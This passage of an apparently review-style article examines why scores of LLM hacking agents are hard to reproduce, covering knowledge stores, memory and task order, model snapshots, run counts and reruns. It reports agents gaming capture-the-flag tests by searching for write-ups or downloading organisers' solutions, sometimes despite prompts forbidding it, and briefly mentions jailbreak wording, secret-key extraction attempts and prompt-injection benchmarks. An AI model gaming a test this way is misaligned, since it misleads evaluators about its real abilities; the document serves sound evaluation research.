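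CRAKEN's filter is a good precaution, and one of the paper's case studies suggests what useful material remains after filtering. The task, macrypto, involves a faulty version of the RC4 cipher written in the programming language Rust. RC4 encrypts a message by combining it with a stream of pseudo-random bytes, and reusing the same stream makes the encryption easy to break. The retriever found write-ups from other competitions about repeated streams in different ciphers, and about an RC4 program in which someone had changed a single operation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used these write-ups to solve the task, which no other agent in the comparison did. The model had to apply lessons from related cases rather than copy an answer, which is much more like how a human uses notes.

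The filter screens write-ups by competition, so it would miss a write-up of the same puzzle from another event. Shao and colleagues also compared their stores and retrieval methods on the same 200 tasks they used for the headline result. Their best version scored 22% and their default version 21%, a difference of two tasks. When researchers try several versions and report the highest score, some of that score is usually luck. Choosing the version on one set of tasks and testing it on another would avoid this problem.

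### An invented example: 15 tasks and nine matching notes

In a hypothetical example, an agent attempts 15 tasks with a knowledge base that includes notes closely matching nine of them. It passes ten, and its designers report a pass rate of 67%.

To find out how much of this comes from the matching notes, the designers rerun each task with only its matching notes removed. When the agent attempts task 4, for example, it still has the notes for the other tasks. The designers then run every task a third time with an empty store.

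| Store | Nine tasks with matching notes | Six other tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 8 | 2 | 10 (67%) |
| Without notes matching the current task | 4 | 2 | 6 (40%) |
| Empty | 3 | 1 | 4 (27%) |

The model and its scaffold pass four tasks without help. General knowledge from the store adds two, and notes about the specific tasks add another four. In symbols, let $p_i(K)$ be the chance of passing task $i$ with store $K$, and let $N_i$ be the notes that match this task. With $n$ tasks, the three expected pass rates are

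$$S_{\text{full}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i(K), \qquad S_{\text{removed}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i(K \setminus N_i), \qquad S_{\text{empty}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i(\varnothing),$$

and the total contribution of the store splits into two parts:

$$S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{empty}} = \underbrace{(S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{removed}})}_{\text{matching notes}} + \underbrace{(S_{\text{removed}} - S_{\text{empty}})}_{\text{everything else in the store}}.$$

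The 40% figure is the most useful of the three for predicting how the agent would do against a new target, because the attacker will have the general notes but no note that matches the target.

Removing the notes and rerunning the agent compares each task with itself. In the example, the agent passed 8 of the 9 tasks with matching notes in the full run and 4 of the same 9 with an empty store, a difference of 44 percentage points. Comparing the two groups of tasks within the full run takes fewer runs, but the difference is larger. The agent passed 89% of the tasks with matching notes and 33% (2 of 6) of those without, a difference of 56 points. Some of that difference comes from the tasks themselves, because designers tend to find notes about familiar problems, which are often easier. In the example, the agent does better on the nine tasks even with an empty store.

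Another common experiment is to empty the store. When Zhu and colleagues did this, the success rate on single attempts fell by about half. So the documents mattered, but the experiment can't show whether the agents benefited from general information about SQL injection or from information specific to the 14 programs. In the invented example, a team that only emptied the store would see six fewer tasks solved, but wouldn't know that four of those six had depended on notes tailored to the test.

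The removal test has some practical difficulties:

- Someone has to decide what counts as a match. Removing only notes that name the task leaves near-copies behind, while removing everything about SQL injection also takes away legitimate general knowledge. Designers can report results for a narrow rule and a broad one.
- The retriever still returns the same number of passages after the removal, so the next-best ones move up. If these are irrelevant, they may distract the agent and make the matching notes look more valuable than they were.
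- Fifteen tasks are very few. In the example, four tasks go from pass to fail when the notes disappear and none goes the other way. If the notes made no difference and each change were a coin toss, all four would go the same way with probability $2 \times (1/2)^4 = 12.5\%$. The designers would need several attempts at each task before drawing a firm conclusion.

Suppose a second team can't get the first team's notes and writes its own. It has never seen the test tasks, so its notes are general, and the model passes six of the 15 tasks with them. Both teams' scores are correct, but they measure the same model with different amounts of help. The second team will probably still report that it failed to replicate the 67% result, and readers may suspect the first team of a mistake or misconduct.

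### When the order of the tasks changes the score

Xu and colleagues reset all their virtual machines before each task so that one attack leaves no traces for the next, but they didn't reset the agent's memory in the experiments on combining tasks. Gioacchini and colleagues object that keeping the memory makes the tasks depend on one another and could distort the evaluation.

The results for a simulated ransomware attack support the objection. With GPT-4, a short description of the goal, and a memory of seven earlier tasks, AutoAttacker succeeded in all three attempts, taking seven rounds of interaction with the model. With the same description and no memory, it failed all three times. With detailed instructions and no memory, it succeeded again but took 15 rounds. The memory therefore had roughly the same effect as detailed instructions. Three attempts per condition is a small sample, but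 a change from 0 out of 3 to 3 out of 3 is hard to attribute to luck alone.

An evaluator who ran the ransomware task first would therefore record a failure, and one who ran it last would probably record a success, with the same model and code. If the 14 tasks were run in random order, the ransomware attack would come after all seven of the others only one time in eight. The attack may not need all seven; Xu and colleagues didn't test smaller sets. But a paper that reports a score for an agent with memory has to state the task order, or nobody can repeat the result.

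Memory also makes an agent's score vary more from run to run. Suppose an early task succeeds 80% of the time, and three later tasks succeed if the agent remembers how it did the early one and fail otherwise. The agent then passes all four tasks 80% of the time and none of them 20% of the time. The average is 3.2 tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.6. Four independent tasks with the same 80% pass rate would have the same average but a standard deviation of only 0.8. One chance failure near the start can therefore make the agent fail much of the test, and a margin of error that treats the tasks as independent will be much too narrow.

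Turning down the model's randomness reduces this problem but does not remove it. Xu and colleagues set GPT-4's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to zero. They describe the success rate at that setting as perfect, but in their own results one attack, on the Log4j software library, worked in only two of three attempts. If the agent had continued to further tasks, its memory would have contained a successful Log4j attack in some rounds of testing and not in others.

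The simplest remedy is to restore the same starting memory before every task. Some researchers will object that this removes what makes the agent interesting, since human attackers learn as they go and a real attack is a chain of steps. The objection is fair, and an evaluator may well want to measure learning. But then a run through fourteen tasks in one fixed order counts as a single observation, however many tasks the agent solves, and the evaluator has to repeat the whole series, preferably in several orders, to find out how much the result varies.

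### Are the reasons for these stores good ones?

The write-ups in CRAKEN's knowledge base more likely helped by giving the model the right technique at the right moment than by giving it newer information. One reason Shao and colleagues give for CRAKEN is the usual argument for a knowledge base, that hacking techniques keep changing after a model's training data ends. But the test tasks come from competitions held between 2017 and 2023, and the models date from October 2024 or later, so the models had probably seen most of the relevant techniques in training.

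The need for current knowledge also can't justify the documents in the specialist-teams experiment, even though its 14 flaws were newer than the model's training data. If the documents were about general types of attack, most of which are many years old, GPT-4 had probably read similar ones. If they were about the new flaws, the agents weren't discovering anything. PentestAgent has a better reason to supply current information, since an attacker who finds a particular version of a program on a server would look up the latest attacks on it. But PentestAgent collects its notes from the live web at test time, so its store differs with the date of the search unless someone saves it. A saved store goes out of date, so a copy from 2024 is suitable for checking a 2024 result but not for judging what an attacker could do in 2026.

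A stronger argument for handcrafted knowledge bases is realism. Professional hackers keep notes, reuse old scripts and remember what worked last time, so testing an agent with nothing to consult may understate the danger. This justifies giving the agent notes that an attacker would plausibly have before choosing a target, but not notes that the designers chose after seeing the target and the test. In a realistic test, the designers would fix the knowledge base before picking the tasks. They would also attribute the score to the model and the knowledge base together, since an attacker with worse notes may get much less out of the same model.

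Some researchers keep their materials private because criminals might use them. Zhu and colleagues gave this as a reason for withholding their code and prompts, and said OpenAI had also asked them to keep the agents confidential. Academics can't easily ignore a company's request when their research depends on its models. The concern about misuse also has some basis, since a working agent could save an unskilled attacker a lot of the time it would take to build one from the paper.

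There is less reason to withhold the documents than the code. Zhu and colleagues found the documents on the public web, so a list of titles would save an attacker little more than an afternoon of searching. The planning structure also seems to have mattered more, and the paper explains it openly. The success rate on single attempts was 13 times lower without that structure, but only about two times lower without the documents. Other researchers have been more open. Shao and colleagues released their attack scripts as well as their write-ups, arguing that open development helps defenders understand the risks. Xu and colleagues published prompt wording that got four language models to answer ten hacking questions, nearly all of which the models had refused before.

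Secrecy also becomes harder to justify as models improve. An agent that succeeded on 18% of single attempts in 2024 is of little use to an attacker who can use a much stronger model in 2026, but researchers still benefit from checking the old result.

A team with good reasons for keeping its store private can still run the removal test. It could publish the pass rates with the full store, with the matching notes removed, and with no store, along with the rule it used for matching. The three pass rates would not help an attacker. Outsiders would have to trust them, but would know how much of the score to attribute to the notes.

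## What reviews of published papers found

Papers on hacking agents have other gaps besides unpublished notes. Many omit the exact model, the number of runs, or the details another team would need to rebuild the systems the agents attacked. Researchers can count these omissions by reading the papers, but they have to run the agent again to learn whether any of them changed a result, and very few have tried.

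### Targets that other teams can't rebuild

Happe and Cito reviewed 19 papers describing 18 testbeds, the sets of vulnerable systems on which researchers test agents. They used Google Scholar to find surveys of the field, collected papers from them, and followed references to find more. Each paper had to be in English, date from 2023 to 2025, and present a penetration-testing agent with results from a documented testbed. Requiring a documented testbed excludes the worst-documented work, so the field as a whole is probably worse than the review suggests.

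For testbeds that researchers built themselves, Happe and Cito give one count in their text and another in their table:

| Self-built testbeds | Released | Specified through CVE numbers | Only coarsely described | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count in the text | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Count from the table | 6 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Table, without four that reuse existing tasks | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Most of the gap seems to come from the definition of "self-built". Four of the ten self-built testbeds in the table, including Cybench, take their tasks from CTF competitions or the VulnHub collection, and the text apparently leaves them out. The remaining difference is probably AutoPenBench, which the table marks as released. The only released testbed in the text is by Happe, Cito and a colleague. The table is the better guide because it classifies each testbed by name. By the table's count, two of the ten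 self-built testbeds are described too vaguely to rebuild, compared with three of six in the text.

Another team may be able to rebuild the targets but still be unable to repeat the test. Happe and Cito classify the testbed from the specialist-teams experiment as reproducible because the paper lists the flaws' CVE numbers, but the agents' documents and prompts are missing.

Other targets exist only on a company's or university's servers. The reviewed papers mention eight CTF platforms, four of which run in the cloud: HackTheBox, TryHackMe, picoCTF and OverTheWire. All four are at least partly free to use, but their operators don't publish build instructions for the challenges, so a researcher can attack a machine but can't archive a copy to rerun later. The commercial platforms, HackTheBox and TryHackMe, also don't guarantee that a machine's software will stay the same, and HackTheBox reserves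 its retired machines for paying customers. In their table, Happe and Cito mark the testbed of the HackSynth agent as released, although its 200 tasks come from picoCTF and OverTheWire and the release would be of little use if those sites removed them.

Scorers can also go out of date. Some testbeds give partial credit when an agent's commands match a list of expected steps. Happe and Cito point out that such a list might include the hacking tool `cme`, while a newer model uses the tool's successor, `nxc`. The agent would then get no credit for the same step, and its score could fall even though the target hasn't changed.

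### Too few runs to notice a change

Happe and Cito write that researchers ran each model between one and six times, with an average of 4.6 and a median of five. Their table also lists ten runs for an agent called RapidPen, and the average is 4.6 only if RapidPen is included, so the true range is one to ten. The table gives no figure for four of the testbeds, although the paper for one of them, Cybench, does state how many attempts the models had. Only half of the papers state how many steps or how much time an agent was allowed.

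Happe and Cito recommend at least five runs per model, a number they took from common practice rather than from a statistical calculation. Five runs are too few to estimate an agent's success rate on a single task precisely. If the agent succeeds in three of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is 15% to 95%.

Comparing two sets of five runs is just as hard. Suppose the original team succeeds on a task four times out of five, and a second team succeeds once. It looks as if something has changed, perhaps because a write-up has gone offline. But there are 252 ways to distribute five successes among ten runs. In 26 of them the first team gets at least four successes, and in another 26 the second team does. If nothing had changed, a split this uneven would therefore still occur with probability

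$$\frac{26+26}{252} \approx 0.21.$$

Averaging over many tasks gives a much more precise overall pass rate. But a new write-up usually affects only one task, and five runs are too few to detect anything but an extreme change in that task's pass rate.

### Which model did the researchers test?

Most papers on language models and security don't identify their model precisely enough for anyone to use the same one. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) checked 72 peer-reviewed papers for nine common pitfalls and found at least one in every paper. The papers appeared at eight leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers assessed each paper independently and then discussed their differences, and a larger group settled any remaining disagreements.

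The most common pitfall was model ambiguity, which means leaving out details, such as the snapshot, that readers need to identify the exact model. It was fully present in 53 papers (73.6%) and partly present in another nine, and none of these 62 papers discussed it. The reviewed papers fall into six topics, such as finding vulnerabilities in code and attacking language models. Hacking agents are not one of the six, so model ambiguity could be more or less common in papers on agents.

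To find out how much the snapshot matters, Evertz and colleagues rebuilt a system for detecting hate speech on the social network X. The system's designers had said only that they used GPT-4, so Evertz and colleagues tried three models that might fit this description:

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 | 88.7% | 87.1% | 82.1% |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 77.2% | 95.5% | 41.0% |
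| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 82.5% | 88.1% | 61.5% |

Recall is the share of hateful posts that the system catches, and precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful. The percentages fit a test set of 416 posts, 156 of them hateful, of which the first model caught 128 and the second 64. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large. The two later models seem to have applied a stricter definition of hate. For example, gpt-4-0613 labeled a post insulting unvaccinated people as hate, while GPT-4.1 labeled it as merely toxic.

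This experiment probably exaggerates the problem. GPT-4.1 is a separate model with its own name, and elsewhere in the paper Evertz and colleagues list gpt-4-0125-preview as a version of GPT-4 Turbo. Only a careless author would call all three "GPT-4". The task also has little to do with hacking, where success depends on whether an exploit works, not on how the model judges borderline cases.

In a second experiment, the researchers compared snapshots that do share a product name. They gave each model a secret key, told it to keep the key confidential, and tried 1,000 times to trick it into revealing the key. One snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed it in 4.6% of attempts and another in 16.1%. The two snapshots of GPT-4 differed by only 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Readers of a paper that omits the snapshot date therefore can't tell whether the omission matters a lot or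 hardly at all.

Even the full name of a model that anyone can download may not identify the exact version tested. People often compress these models by storing their numbers with fewer bits, which is called quantization. Evertz and colleagues tested two 4-bit versions of CodeLlama 7b from different sources. One revealed the key in 15% of attempts and the other in 58%.

An unclear model version is especially problematic when an agent also has live internet access. If a rerun gives a different score, the web may have changed, or the second team may have used a different model snapshot. A team that knows the original snapshot and can still get it can rule out a difference in models.

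### Why scores from different papers aren't comparable

Published scores rarely show which of two agents is better. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 peer-reviewed papers published between January 2023 and March 2026, covering defensive work, such as malware analysis, as well as hacking. Papers on the same kind of task used test sets that differed in realism, size, range of vulnerabilities, and criteria for a correct answer. Of the 100 papers, 36 used fully real material and 47 mixed real components with artificial ones. If one agent had a 40% success rate against copies of real websites and another had the same rate against a small simulated network, the two scores would be barely comparable.

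A comparison within one paper avoids this problem, but only 28 of the papers compared their system with another agent, and only nine with a plain language model. Some of the comparisons are hard to repeat. Happe and Cito found that five papers used PentestGPT as a baseline, and its results can depend on the person using it. Other papers used ZAP, an automated scanner for web vulnerabilities. In one of its modes, ZAP stops after a minute by default, so a paper that doesn't report the settings may have compared its agent with a scan that was cut short.

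Nie and colleagues also found that stored knowledge is common. Of the 100 papers, 29 used retrieval from a vector store, and 25 gave their agents a vulnerability knowledge base. Only 26 included any ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one component to measure its effect. Readers therefore often can't tell how much the stored knowledge contributed and how much the model did.

Half of the papers used fully public test data, though their agents weren't necessarily public. The survey counts the specialist-teams paper as fully public, for example, even though its agent isn't. For 49 papers, the survey records no access conditions, usually because the paper didn't state any. Only 18 papers measured consistency. Nie and colleagues include stability across prompts, tasks or environments in that count, as well as stability across runs, so fewer than 18 may have measured the variation between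 identical runs.

Reviewers have paid less attention to live internet access. Happe and Cito make recommendations on topics such as model choice, number of runs and cost reporting, but they don't ask authors to say whether the agent could reach the web. None of the nine pitfalls in *Chasing Shadows* concerns what a model looks up during a test, although one covers test answers in its training data. These reviews therefore don't show how many published scores depend on web access.

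### Attempts to run published agents again

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of a hacking agent's original score with its score when rerun using the same model snapshot, notes and tasks. The closest studies test whether the software still runs or try existing agents on new tasks.

In *From Runnable to Verifiable*, Chen (2026) audited 104 papers in which language models or agents exploit, reproduce or repair real vulnerabilities. Only 59 had code or other materials that Chen could reach online. Links for two more worked during the first check but expired before Chen downloaded the files, because they pointed to a hosting service meant for anonymous peer review.

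Chen then tried to run the materials from 18 of the 59 papers. Ten completed their stated workflow without changes, and an eleventh did after Chen installed some missing software. Chen checked only whether the workflows finished, not whether they reproduced the published scores. The usual causes of failure were missing or incompatible lists of required software and dependence on outside services or datasets. If the sample is typical, about a third of the 104 papers come with materials that another researcher can run. With only 18 attempts, though, the true share could be between about a fifth and nearly a half.

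Five of the seven failures were penetration-testing agents: PentestGPT, AutoPT, PentestAgent, VulnBot and ReaperAI. But Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, got four of these five working. They tested them, along with an agent called Cochise, on several sets of tasks. One was XBOW, a collection of 104 web-hacking challenges, where they gave each agent three attempts and reported the best result:

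| Agent | Chen's audit | XBOW with GPT-4o | XBOW with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | Failed | 27% | 42% |
| AutoPT | Failed | 28% | 40% |
| PentestAgent | Failed | 34% | 49% |
| VulnBot | Failed | 39% | 45% |
| Cochise | Not in the sample | 34% | 43% |

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Chen allowed only small repairs, such as installing listed dependencies, and limited each container to 2 GB of memory. Deng and colleagues may have made larger repairs or used different versions of the code. Two of them, Deng and Liu, had also led the work on the original PentestGPT, so they knew that agent better than an outsider would. Whether a second team can get an agent to run seems to depend a good deal on its effort and inside knowledge.

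The new scores can't be used to confirm or refute the original ones, because the tasks and models were mostly different. They do show how much a ranking can depend on the model, since VulnBot came first with GPT-4o and PentestAgent came first with GPT-5. The gaps between these two agents are only about four or five tasks, so they may be partly due to chance. PentestAgent's live web search may also have affected its scores. Unless Deng and colleagues turned it off, the search probably returned different pages from those found in its designers' 2024 runs. Deng and colleagues also used the comparison to introduce their own agent, PentestGPT v2, and researchers who do this have less reason to get the best results from older agents.

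*LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) describes a smaller trial of 20 existing agents on three known web flaws. Only three agents showed comprehensive capabilities. This trial also tested agents on new tasks rather than checking published results.

Chen came closer to a true rerun with scripts from a 2025 project in which Lotfi, Katsis and Bertino used language models to reproduce known software flaws. The project published scripts for 102 cases, and Chen reran the scripts but not the system behind them. In a pilot sample, only three of the ten cases that the project had reported as successes showed any sign of the flaw when Chen ran the scripts unchanged. Many of the pilot's failures arose because the scripts tried to download packages for old versions of Linux from servers that no longer offered them. Three cases in the pilot worked after Chen changed a few lines,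 for instance to point the scripts at an archive of old packages. This is direct evidence that results can stop being reproducible simply because the software available on the internet has changed.

Some of the scripts that did run weren't testing the flaws they were meant to test. In 58 of the 102 cases, the script contained a different CVE number from the one on its folder, and at least some of these scripts did test the wrong flaw. Chen also took 30 cases that showed signs of a flaw and ran them against software in which the flaw should have been fixed. The signs still appeared in 20 of them. One script, meant to exploit a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, crashed the program as expected, but it did so by passing an empty value to an internal function. That can crash any version of OpenSSL, including the one with the official fix.

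## What controlled experiments found

A researcher can measure the effect of web access or stored notes by running the same agents on the same tasks twice and changing only that. Few teams have done this cleanly with hacking tasks. The largest experiment changed the instructions about looking up solutions but left the web connected. The most careful comparisons of agents with and without web access used exam questions.

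### Telling agents not to look up solutions

Kouremetis and colleagues gave 22 models from seven companies the same scaffold and the same 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks. Each agent could use a command line, search the web and read web pages. It had one attempt at each task, limited to 30 minutes or 1,000 steps.

The researchers ran the whole set under each of three prompts. The baseline prompt had no rule about cheating. The standard prompt included instructions to exploit the actual flaw and not to search for the solution. The severe prompt included a list of forbidden actions and a warning that a correct flag obtained through them would count as a failure. This gave 1,518 runs. They excluded the 23 runs of Grok 4.20 under the standard prompt because the model mostly stopped without doing anything.

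The researchers then audited every run. A language model read the transcript, and a program scanned it for suspicious patterns. Where the two disagreed, the model reconsidered, and a person settled any remaining disagreements. From the resulting labels, the researchers calculated a clean solve rate, the share of tasks that an agent passed with no sign that it had looked up the solution or found it in the test's own files.

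| | No rule | Standard prompt | Severe prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an attempt to find the solution | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Pass rate | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Clean solve rate | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Share of passes involving a looked-up or leaked solution | 37.1% | 14.7% | 5.9% |

With no rule, 78 of the 210 passes involved a looked-up or leaked solution, a much higher share than audits of older logs had found. DeepSeek-R1, the only model that never tried to find such a solution, passed no tasks. Agents used web search in 161 of the 167 baseline runs with an attempt, so the open web connection caused most of the problem and badly protected test files caused little. Under the severe prompt, agents used web search in only 25 runs. Runs in which they looked for the answer in the test's files rose slightly, from 15 to 20, and seven models did this under the severe prompt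 but not at baseline.

The standard prompt had almost no effect on how many tasks the agents passed. Excluding Grok 4.20, the 21 models passed 205 tasks at baseline and 204 under the standard prompt, but their clean passes rose from 130 to 174, so many of the baseline lookups were probably shortcuts on tasks the agents could solve without them. Under the severe prompt, the same models passed 181 tasks, 173 of them cleanly. The agents looked up even less than under the standard prompt but gained no clean passes, perhaps because the lookups they gave up were on tasks they couldn't solve without them. The harsher wording may also have made some agents too cautious.

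In two of the baseline transcripts, agents looked up solutions after very different amounts of work. On one web task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked for more than 200 messages, ran out of approaches to try, then searched for a write-up and used the method it described. On a reverse-engineering task, Claude Opus 4.8 stopped trying after about 40 messages because the program looked complicated, then downloaded the organisers' solution. The first agent probably couldn't have passed without the write-up, but the second might have passed if it had kept going.

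Lee and colleagues also tried a prompt against cheating and got a different result. They tested D-CIPHER, a hacking agent without a web search tool, using two models on 180 tasks from the NYU CTF Bench. When they told it to rely on its own reasoning and not on prior knowledge of the assignment, the total solved across both models fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. They think the agent was recalling solutions from its training data. But the instruction may also have discouraged it from using ordinary security knowledge, and the drop is only about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

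### Why the clean solve rate differs from an offline score

Removing the passes that involved a lookup doesn't recover the score that the agent would have achieved offline. The results for Claude Opus 4.8 show how large the gap can be:

| Claude Opus 4.8, 23 tasks | Clean passes | Other passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 8 | 11 | 19 |
| Standard prompt | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Severe prompt | 14 | 0 | 14 |

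At baseline, Opus 4.8 searched for the solution on 15 of the 23 tasks and passed the other eight, for a clean solve rate of 35%. When the researchers told it not to search, it solved 20 tasks cleanly, or 87%. The baseline runs alone would therefore have understated how many tasks it could solve without searching for the solution.

The audit rules widen this gap. Searching for a write-up counts as cheating even if the search returns nothing, so an agent that makes one such search and then solves the task by itself gets no clean pass. The rule makes sense for measuring how often agents try to cheat, but it makes the clean solve rate a lower bound on skill. The pass rate is a rough upper bound, though an agent that spends less time searching can exceed it, as Opus 4.8 did by one task.

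For all 22 models together, the lower and upper limits are 26.1% and 41.5% at baseline, and 34.4% and 36.6% under the severe prompt. Telling agents not to look things up therefore gives a much more precise estimate than sorting the runs afterwards. Counting only the tasks on which an agent didn't try to look anything up would give Opus 4.8 a baseline score of 100%, which is clearly too high, since it probably searched more often on the harder tasks.

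Rankings based on the clean solve rate are also unreliable. Opus 4.8 ranked eighth of the 22 models at baseline but first under the standard prompt. Its baseline rank reflects how often it searched more than how well it can hack.

The same problem affects estimates of task difficulty. At baseline, no model cleanly solved any of five tasks, which together account for 40 of the 78 passes with a looked-up or leaked solution. But under the severe prompt, five models cleanly solved frog-waf and four cleanly solved diffecient, so these two tasks are not beyond current models. The other three do look hard, with only one clean solve among them across all three prompts.

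The experiment shows how agents respond to a rule, but it can't show how much internet access adds to their scores, because it didn't include an arm without an internet connection. All three prompts left the web tools available and the rules permitted general research, so even the clean passes under the severe prompt may have benefited from the web. An offline arm would have measured the effect directly, though it would not have removed any solutions that the models remembered from training.

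### How much scores vary by chance

Kouremetis and colleagues ran each combination of model, task and prompt only once, so they couldn't directly measure how much results varied by chance. Instead, they looked at cases where a model had attempted the same task under two prompts without any sign of cheating. In 18.9% of these cases, the model passed under one prompt and failed under the other.

From this figure one can estimate how far two complete runs through the 23 tasks would differ by luck. For each task, let $D_i$ be 1 if the agent fails the first time and passes the second, −1 if the reverse happens, and 0 if the outcome stays the same. If both kinds of change are equally likely, $D_i$ has an average of zero and a variance of 0.189. Treating the tasks as independent, the difference between the two totals has a standard deviation of

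$$\sqrt{23 \times 0.189} \approx 2.1 \text{ tasks},$$

and 95% of differences fall within about $1.96 \times 2.1 \approx 4$ tasks either way. That is a range of about 18 percentage points in either direction. If a team tested the same model twice and its score went from 12 tasks to 9, it would have no good reason to think that anything had changed. Four rounds of testing under each condition would halve the range to about two tasks.

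The rise in clean solves for Opus 4.8, from 8 to 20, is far outside this range, but many smaller changes are within it. In a summary on their company's website, Kouremetis and colleagues report that the severe prompt made four models cheat more, but in the paper they treat such increases as ordinary variation. The paper's interpretation is more convincing, since one of its examples is a model that went from no cheated passes to two.

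The estimate of 18.9% is approximate. The prompts differed between the two attempts and may have caused some of the changes in outcome, which would make the estimate too high. It could also be too low, because it leaves out the tasks on which agents tried to cheat, and those may be the ones that an honest attempt could either pass or fail. The figure also averages over models of very different ability, and a model that can do about half the tasks will usually vary more than one that can do almost none. If a model passes a task with probability $p$, two attempts disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 50% when $p$ is one half and close to zero when the model almost always passes or almost always fails.

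Some of this variation comes from the test software. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, studied benchmarks for prompt injection, an attack in which hidden instructions trick an agent into misusing its tools. One benchmark, Agent Security Bench, stores the agent's tools in a Python collection that has no fixed order. Python lists the tools in an order that depends on a random number called the hash seed, which is unrelated to the agent or the attack. The seed therefore determines whether the malicious tool appears first or last in the prompt.

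When the researchers reran the seven agents with the same seed and server, every agent gave identical results on all 400 cases. A new seed changed up to 17% of an agent's results, but the overall attack success rate moved by at most 5 percentage points because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. The calculation above predicts shifts of similar size, with a standard deviation of about 2 points when 17% of 400 results change.

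Fixing the order of the tools makes a test repeatable, but the order chosen can still affect the score. Sorting the tools alphabetically instead of in reverse raised the attack success rate by up to 19 points, because the benchmark's naming convention put the malicious tools first. An evaluator who ran only the alphabetical version might never notice the effect.

These experiments measured whether agents resist attacks, so the percentages don't apply to agents that carry out attacks. But the same cause could easily affect a hacking agent with a knowledge base, since the scaffold has to order the retrieved passages. In a related test, Bounite and Iklassov had seven language models approve or block an agent's proposed actions, then presented the same evidence in a different order. The most stable model changed its decision on 7% of the actions, and the others changed theirs on between 17% and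 91%.

### Disconnecting the web in security tests

Lee and colleagues came closest to testing web access on CTF tasks when they added web search to D-CIPHER. Across three models and the 180 NYU tasks, the agent solved 24.1% (130 of 540) with search and 12.6% (68 of 540) without.

The logs contain 71 attempts at cheating. In 63, the agent copied the flag from an outside source, and in eight it followed a write-up. Cheating could therefore explain all 62 extra successes, although some attempts may have failed or been on the same task.

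The researchers gave one version of the agent web access and also prompted it to begin each task with a search, as human competitors usually do. The comparison therefore measured the combined effect of both changes. An agent with web access but no such prompt might have searched less often and gained less.

*SEC-bench Pro* (2026) provides a less direct comparison, using real software flaws. Its tasks require an agent to write an input that triggers a known memory error, given the type of flaw and the source files to review. The researchers first tested OpenAI's Codex agent on 137 flaws in the Linux kernel with internet access. The logs showed it opening the official fix for one flaw and downloading the original test program for another, so they ran the tests again offline:

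| Model in Codex | Earlier runs, with internet | Final runs, offline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 122 of 137 (89%) | 106 of 137 (77%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 105 of 137 (77%) | 72 of 137 (53%) |

The researchers warn against attributing the difference to internet access, because they had also tightened the grading. The agent's program ran with full administrator rights in the earlier runs, but in the final runs it had to work from an ordinary user account wherever a real attacker would have only that. Of 73 GPT-5.5 successes under the old grading, 49 failed when the researchers replayed them from an ordinary account. The offline agents may have adapted to the stricter rule, since GPT-5.5 still solved 78 of the 98 tasks the rule affected. Separating the two effects would require running the old grading offline or the new grading online.

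### Disconnecting the web in question answering

Wang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, but with medical questions. They ran an open research agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, with and without web search on six sets of questions, and checked how often it found a page that gave the answer to the question:

| Question set | Search off | Search on | Questions where it found the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
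| MedQA | 89.0% | 91.3% | 2.7% |
| MMLU (medical) | 92.0% | 94.9% | 7.7% |
| MedMCQA | 72.5% | 87.3% | 24.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5% | 40.6% | 0.9% |
| HLE (medical) | 15.4% | 24.8% | 2.0% |
| Medbullets | 73.2% | 76.2% | 3.0% |

Web access raised the agent's score on every question set, and finding ready-made answers online explains only part of the gain. On MedXpertQA, the score rose by 12 points even though the agent found such answers to less than 1% of the questions. The rest of the improvement presumably came from ordinary research, or from leaks that the detection method missed. On MedMCQA, the agent found answers to almost a quarter of the questions, but it still scored about 85% on the remaining ones, compared with 72.5% on the whole set without search.

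Wang and colleagues say that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%, citing HLE (Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts). This figure seems to be the difference between the agent's overall score of 24.8% and its score of 20.8% on questions where its searches found no benchmark-related pages. But the agent found the actual answer to only three of the 149 questions, which can't have added more than about 2 points. The questions where it found benchmark-related pages may simply differ in difficulty from the rest.

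Frequent lookups may inflate a score only slightly. Gemini Deep Research found the answers to 60 of its 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 97% without search, which left little room for improvement, and 99% with it. The effect could be much larger on difficult CTF tasks, because an agent can't guess a flag as it might guess a multiple-choice answer.

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, tested the effect of blocking a single website, Hugging Face. This experiment, run at Scale AI, produced the 15% drop that NIST reported. They measured the drop only on questions where the agent had previously retrieved a copy of the benchmark from that site, which were about 3.4% of HLE, 1% of SimpleQA (short factual questions) and 2% to 4% of GPQA (graduate-level science questions). A drop of 15 percentage points on 3.4% of the questions lowers the score for the whole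 benchmark by only about half a point. The drops that Han and colleagues found on whole benchmarks were modest.

When the researchers blocked Hugging Face and reran the GPQA questions on which agents had found the benchmark, the accuracy of Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research agent fell. An earlier comparison between these questions and the rest of GPQA had hidden the effect. The agents did no better on the leaked questions, perhaps because those questions were harder. Rerunning the same questions was a good design because it avoids comparing easy questions with hard ones.

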